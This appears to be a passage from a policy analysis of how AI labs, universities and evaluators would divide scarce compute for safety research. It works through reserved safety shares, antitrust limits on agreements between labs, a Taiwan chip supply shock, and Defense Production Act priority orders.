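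A government that mainly wants to slow AI could therefore undermine part of its goal by requiring more safety research. To avoid this, it could lower the cap on capability research or reserve the compute for work with fewer side effects.

Gan tests how much this uncertainty matters by having a regulator choose fixed shares before knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten where safety research doesn't improve capability, the regulator's choice raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best option on the same list. In the other three, it can raise the probability by as much as 5.9 points. When safety research also speeds up capability research, customers lose less, and the regulator could have justified reserving more compute for safety. This side effect therefore gives auditors a reason to measure how much safety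 research improves capability, but it isn't necessarily a reason to reserve less compute.

### Would safety researchers rather have money?

At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, 25 percent of its compute would cost about $190 million a week, or $10 billion a year. Its safety researchers might not be able to make good use of that much compute, just as Leike's team was not yet ready to use its full share in 2023. If a lab had a strict minimum and too few good projects, it might run wasteful experiments to meet the minimum.

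AI agents weaken this objection, but people still have to choose the problems and check the results. Anthropic's agents cost $22.50 an hour in their safety experiment. At that rate, $190 million would pay for more than 8 million hours of work a week, far more than any safety team could review.

A lab could start with a lower minimum and raise it as its safety team grew. It could also meet part of the requirement by hiring safety researchers or giving money to outside groups, but then, as with a budget share, it could comply while giving its safety team few chips. Donated compute would be easier to check and could go to university groups and evaluators that already have projects waiting.

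### Agreements between competitors

A lab that reserved 25 percent of its compute for safety could fall behind competitors that reserved none, so labs may prefer to commit together. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or hold back products.

The legal risk could depend on where the labs took the compute from. If they agreed to take it from customers during a shortage, customers would get less service and probably pay more. If they agreed to take it from capability research, customers would keep their service, and might get more service at lower prices if some of the freed compute went to them. But the labs would still be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

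A legal minimum would largely avoid the problem, because each lab would be following the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Labs could also act separately. One could announce a minimum and publish audited figures, and the others could decide for themselves whether to follow. Larsen and Dean hope audited disclosures will lead to this kind of "race to the top". According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference, though that would not by itself give safety researchers more compute.

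Disclosure could create its own competition problem. If every lab published a detailed split of its compute every two weeks, each would soon know when a rival had started a large training run. That could make it easier for labs to coordinate without a formal agreement. They could reduce this risk by publishing broad categories and showing the details only to the auditor.

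## What a deeper supply shock would do to each group

During the shortages of 2023 and 2026, suppliers delivered more AI chips every year, but demand grew faster. In a supply shock, deliveries of new chips would suddenly fall well below what buyers had planned on, while the chips already in data centers kept running. No such shock has happened since AI labs became large buyers, so any forecast has to rely on arithmetic and on how people behaved in milder shortages.

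### The supply at risk

The most obvious cause of a large shock is lost production in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips at 92 percent, though it relies partly on a source from 2021. Logic chips are the processors that do a GPU's calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the share of a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, at around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. TSMC has little spare capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

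The extreme case is a war over Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance that China will invade the island in the next decade. In January 2024 scenarios carried by The Columbian, Bloomberg Economics assumed that production of smartphones and similar electronics would fall in line with the supply of advanced chips, by 60 percent in a blockade and 85 percent in a war. A power shortage could cause a smaller disruption. Taiwan's grid gets a third of its fuel from the Middle East, the Daily Herald reported, and any interruption at TSMC would complicate big technology companies' plans to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026.

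Bloomberg's percentages don't apply directly to AI chips, which also need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, the main kind of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic chips.

If a disruption cut only logic production by 60 percent, the remaining 40 percent would still be more than three times what AI chips had been using, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for it. If it cut packaging by 60 percent, AI chip output would fall by more than half, however much buyers paid. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI. The trade publication Capacity reports that TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. Until then, making more logic chips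 in Arizona would do little to protect AI buyers from a loss of packaging in Taiwan.

### Why labs would first see a shortfall against plans

A lab's existing chips would keep working after deliveries fell, because AI chips typically last a few years and most are new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so at least two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

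But labs plan to have far more compute than they do now. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and plans to have 400 a year later. If deliveries run 40 percent below plan, it receives 180 new units instead of 300 and ends the year with 280, which is 30 percent less than planned but 2.8 times what it started with. If deliveries run 60 percent below plan, it ends with 220 units, which is 45 percent less than planned but 2.2 times what it started with.

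The shortfall would also take time to appear. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation took three months, only about 16 million were running. If sales stopped completely, a lab growing its compute fourfold a year would keep installing chips for about three months. About three months after that, its compute would be 30 percent below plan.

The richest labs could make up part of the gap by taking over chips that others are using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that major AI companies will be able to keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Anthropic has already done this, agreeing in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

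Deals like this would shift the cuts to everyone else. The five largest labs used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If they had doubled their compute while the total stayed fixed, the amount left for other users would have fallen from 9.9 million to 3.8 million, a cut of 62 percent. Google and Meta would probably have kept the chips they use to choose ads and posts, leaving even less for small renters. In a shock, a frontier lab might only grow more slowly than planned, while a university group could lose chips it was already using.

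### A lab 30 percent below plan

Suppose a lab planned to have 100 units of compute but has only 70. It had planned to use the starting split in Gan's model, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The table shows what each use would get under different rules for dividing the 70 units.

| How managers divide the compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
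|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 100 units | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 35 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Customers in full, equal cuts to research | 22.7 | 2.3 | 45 |
| Customers in full, then capability research | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| Capability research in full, equal cuts to the rest | 50 | 2 | 18 |
| Customers in full, 5% of the total reserved for safety | 21.5 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Customers in full, 5 units reserved for safety | 20 | 5 | 45 |

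If the lab is 30 percent short of compute and managers serve customers in full, safety research loses 55 percent of its planned compute. If they protect capability research next, safety research gets nothing, because capability research could use every remaining chip and would still have only half of what it planned.

It is hard to say which rule a lab would follow. Scarce compute sells at a higher price, which gives a lab reason to put customers first, and it needs their money to pay for its long contracts. But in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let paying customers run into usage limits while most of its compute went to other things. Managers would probably cut everything somewhat. They are unlikely to cut safety research to zero, because some of it supports releases and all of it together uses very little compute.

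A reserved share of 5 percent would leave safety research with 3.5 units, the same 30 percent loss as the lab as a whole. A fixed reservation would protect all 5 units, but capability research would then get 20 units instead of 22.7, a further loss of 12 percent.

The fixed reservation works this well only if the lab bases it on the compute it expects to have. If the lab had planned to quadruple its compute, it started the year with 25 units. A reservation fixed at 5 percent of that, or 1.25 units, would protect less than safety research would get from equal cuts. A lab could avoid this by promising whichever is larger, 5 percent of its actual compute or a number of chip-hours that it updates every year from its plan. The percentage would apply during normal growth, with the chip-hours taking over in a shock.

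A safety team could also fall far short of its plan without losing any of the compute it already had. If it started with 1.25 units and now had 2.3, it would have almost twice as much as a year earlier. But if an experiment on the lab's newest model took three times as much compute as one on the old model, the team would have enough for fewer experiments than before. It might also have hired people to use the 2.7 units it had planned for but didn't get.

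A war would probably reduce demand for AI as well as the supply of chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war over Taiwan would cut US output by 6.6 percent and world output by 9.6 percent in the first year, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. If customers then wanted 36 units instead of 45, the lab would have 34 of its 70 units left for research, and equal cuts would give safety 3.1. But a lab with less revenue may not be able to pay for all 70.

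### How far 2023 is a guide

The best-documented case of a safety team running short of compute is OpenAI's Superalignment team, during the first shortage, when total supply was still growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Managers could have given the team more chips from new deliveries without taking any from other teams. Nobody outside the labs has seen how managers divide a supply that has almost stopped growing. They might cut safety research more deeply because every chip has a more urgent use, or spare it because cutting it would free up so few chips.

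The OpenAI case also involves only one team at one company, during a period that included a board crisis. It can show that a safety team may get very little compute when chips are scarce, but not how much worse off a larger shortage would leave such a team.

The universities' experience in 2023 is a poor guide to a long shock because the shortage eased before most of their machines wore out. If Taiwan's factories stopped for two years, some universities would have to replace a cluster during the shock, and others would have to keep machines running well past their normal life.

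There is hardly any record of evaluators' access in 2023, because labs were only beginning to invite them to test models. There is more evidence from the 2026 shortage about usage limits and prices, but nobody has published how many tokens labs gave evaluators before and after it began.

The same cut in compute would probably also harm a safety team more now than in 2023, because the team would now lose some of its AI agents' labor too.

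### Who would lose access first

People usually lose access to compute when an arrangement comes up for renewal. Hourly rental prices can change daily, OpenAI's managers reviewed team budgets every quarter, and a NAIRR allocation lasts up to 12 months. The table uses these intervals to predict the rough order in which groups would lose access.

| Who | What their access depends on | When they could lose it | Basis for the prediction |
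|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who rent GPUs by the hour | Market price | Within weeks | Observed: the newest chips doubled in price in six weeks in 2026 |
| Long-range safety teams in labs | Managers' quotas | At the next budget review | Observed at OpenAI; inferred for other labs |
| Evaluators running optional tests | A lab's credits and rate limits | When a pilot or agreement ends, or sooner if limits tighten | Inferred |
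| Academics with donated cloud time | Companies' goodwill | When the allocation ends | Mostly inferred: some donors paused, for unknown reasons |
| Users of university and public machines | Ownership | When the machines wear out | Observed for short shortages; inferred for long ones |
| Staff running required tests and safeguards | A rule that work can't proceed without them | If the lab or a regulator changes the rule | Rule observed at OpenAI; its strength in a shock inferred |

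The top and bottom of this order are fairly certain. Small renters have no contracts and own no machines, and in 2023 large cloud companies were already turning away customers who could not pay in advance. Universities that own their GPUs could keep using them, though with longer queues.

The middle of the order is much less certain. Embedded evaluators should be slightly harder to cut than safety teams, because they may be allowed to report publicly that the lab refused a request, while managers can cut a safety team's quota without telling anyone outside the lab. But evaluators run many of their tests on the same inference chips that customers want, so a lower rate limit could slow them down well before the next budget meeting.

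The first groups to lose access won't necessarily lose the most. A group that rents compute for a few weeks can rent again when prices fall, but a university whose cluster fails during a long shock may be left without one because it can't buy a replacement.

Long contracts put the labs in a better position than any of these groups, but they secure access only to chips that already exist. If some of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for depends on chips TSMC has yet to make, Anthropic's supplier may be unable to deliver it on time. Anthropic would then have to find chips elsewhere or use fewer, which would affect its safety teams at the next budget review.

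OpenAI's monitoring rule protects the compute for monitoring because training can't go ahead unless monitoring does. Outside evaluators have had less power. METR, for example, got only a week with an early version of GPT-4.5 before the model's release. If a law made releases wait for an outside report, a lab that wanted to sell its new model would have to find compute for the evaluator, even during a supply shock.

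### Could scarcity help safety research?

Capability research uses so much compute that a shock could slow it more than it slows safety research. In the example where managers serve customers in full and cut all research by the same percentage, capability research loses 27.3 units and safety research loses 2.7. A delay to the next frontier model would also give safety researchers more time to study the current one.

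Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of how large this benefit could be. The table applies Gan's square-root curves to the 70-unit lab, again with the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The pace under the original plan is 100 percent.

| Capability and safety units, after customers get 45 | Pace of capability research | Pace of learning about safety |
|---|---|---|
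| 22.7 and 2.3 | 67% | 84% |
| 25 and 0 | 71% | 50% |
| 20 and 5 | 63% | 100% |

With equal cuts to research, safety progress slows about half as much as capability progress, so the lab learns more about safety for each step forward in capability than under the original plan. In this example, that holds as long as safety research keeps at least 0.8 of its 5 units. If managers cut it below that, the shock leaves safety further behind.

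This is a serious argument, but Gan assumed the curves rather than measuring them. The result depends heavily on how much safety learning is possible without dedicated compute. If all of it needed compute and followed the same square-root curve, equal cuts would slow both safety and capability research to 67 percent of their previous speed, and safety would gain nothing relative to capability. This scenario becomes more realistic as AI agents take over more research.

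A stalled training run could also free chips for safety work. Suppose a lab needs 30 units at once for a frontier run but has only 22.7 for all its capability research. Until it gets the other 7.3, some chips might sit idle, and safety researchers could use them for short experiments. However, managers could instead train a smaller model, spread the training over more months, or use the chips to serve customers who are already waiting. The closest real case is OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, and the company did not say who used the chips. Safety teams would benefit most if they had small jobs ready that could stop whenever the lab needed the chips back.

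Scarcity could also push researchers toward methods that need less compute. Memory savings like the Brown University team's, which more than halved the training time of a small model, are more attractive when nobody can buy more chips. The gap between universities and labs would also grow more slowly. When a lab quadruples its compute in a year and a university adds 17.8 percent, the ratio of the lab's compute to the university's grows about 3.4-fold. If neither can buy chips, the ratio stays the same, unless the lab rents chips that the university had been using.

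Methods that use less compute would not help much with dangers that appear only in large models. Many academics already choose work that fits on a few GPUs, so a shock would mostly affect the groups that had managed larger projects.

METR might benefit more than the other groups because it is short of staff. If a shock cut frontier releases from eight a year to four, METR could spend twice as long on each. Higher token prices would hurt, but METR would gain more from the extra time than it would lose from a larger bill, at least while labs pay for much of the compute. For a university group that pays list prices, the larger bill would outweigh the extra time.

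An accident or a new regulation could also lead a lab to give safety higher priority. OpenAI put security and alignment work ahead of frontier training after the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could have a similar effect by requiring tests before release. Both would help work on known, immediate dangers more than long-range research. A government dealing with a war might relax testing rules to get new models sooner.

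### When a government decides who goes first

In a severe shock, the US government could put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts when national defense needs it. The government gives such a contract a priority rating, and the company must then fill it before lower-rated or unrated work, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone.

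According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the president to first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. After a blockade of Taiwan, it would be easy to argue that AI chips met both conditions.

Priority ratings are routine in defense. *Defense Production Act*, a report from the US government's audit office, GAO, counted more than 2.5 million of them between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years. Presidents have also used the Defense Production Act outside the military. It helped the government prioritize vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Congressional Research Service also lists baby formula deliveries among its uses. None of these cases involved AI compute, so they show only that the power can extend well beyond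 weapons.

The closest the government has come to using the Defense Production Act on a frontier lab was a threat against Anthropic in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that he might invoke the Act to make the company provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By the end of that week, the administration had apparently dropped the idea and declared the company a supply chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about chips, but a lab that had to serve the government first would need inference compute to do it.

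Suppose the government claimed 7 of the lab's remaining 70 units. If managers still served other customers in full, research would have 18 units, and equal cuts would leave safety with 1.6 instead of 2.3. A voluntary promise to reserve 5 units for safety would not block the government's claim, because a rated order takes legal priority over a company's own plans. Managers could still keep the promise, but capability research would then fall to 13 units, so they would be under more pressure to break it than in any of the earlier cases.

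Priority orders could also help public research. In March 2026, the administration gave the Department of Energy authority to allocate contracts for energy needs under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. That August, the department issued *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an order on how it passes priority-rating authority to the contractors that manage its sites. Contractors run Argonne and Oak Ridge, where the government plans new AI supercomputers. If those machines qualified for a rating, the laboratories might get GPUs before commercial buyers. Academic safety researchers would benefit only if the department shared the machines through NAIRR.

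The government could go further and use the law to acquire GPUs for a public research cloud. It would have to explain why university or safety research was necessary for national defense, which is harder than justifying military systems. Priority ratings only change who gets existing chips, so each GPU that went to the public cloud would leave one fewer for companies and other agencies.

Most of the law's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress later revived them for a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then extended them to December 11, 2026, as part of a temporary spending law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the spending law had taken effect.

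A House bill would extend the powers to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Under that version, a president could still redirect AI chips after an attack on Taiwan by declaring an emergency, but would find it much harder to use the law to get chips for safety researchers in an ordinary shortage like that of 2026.

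Britain's promise to give the UK AI Security Institute priority on public research computers covers only machines the government already pays for, so ministers can keep it without taking chips from a private company. In a supply shock, the promise would protect only part of the institute's work. The institute could run open-weight models on those machines, but to test a new closed model it would need inference from the lab that made it.
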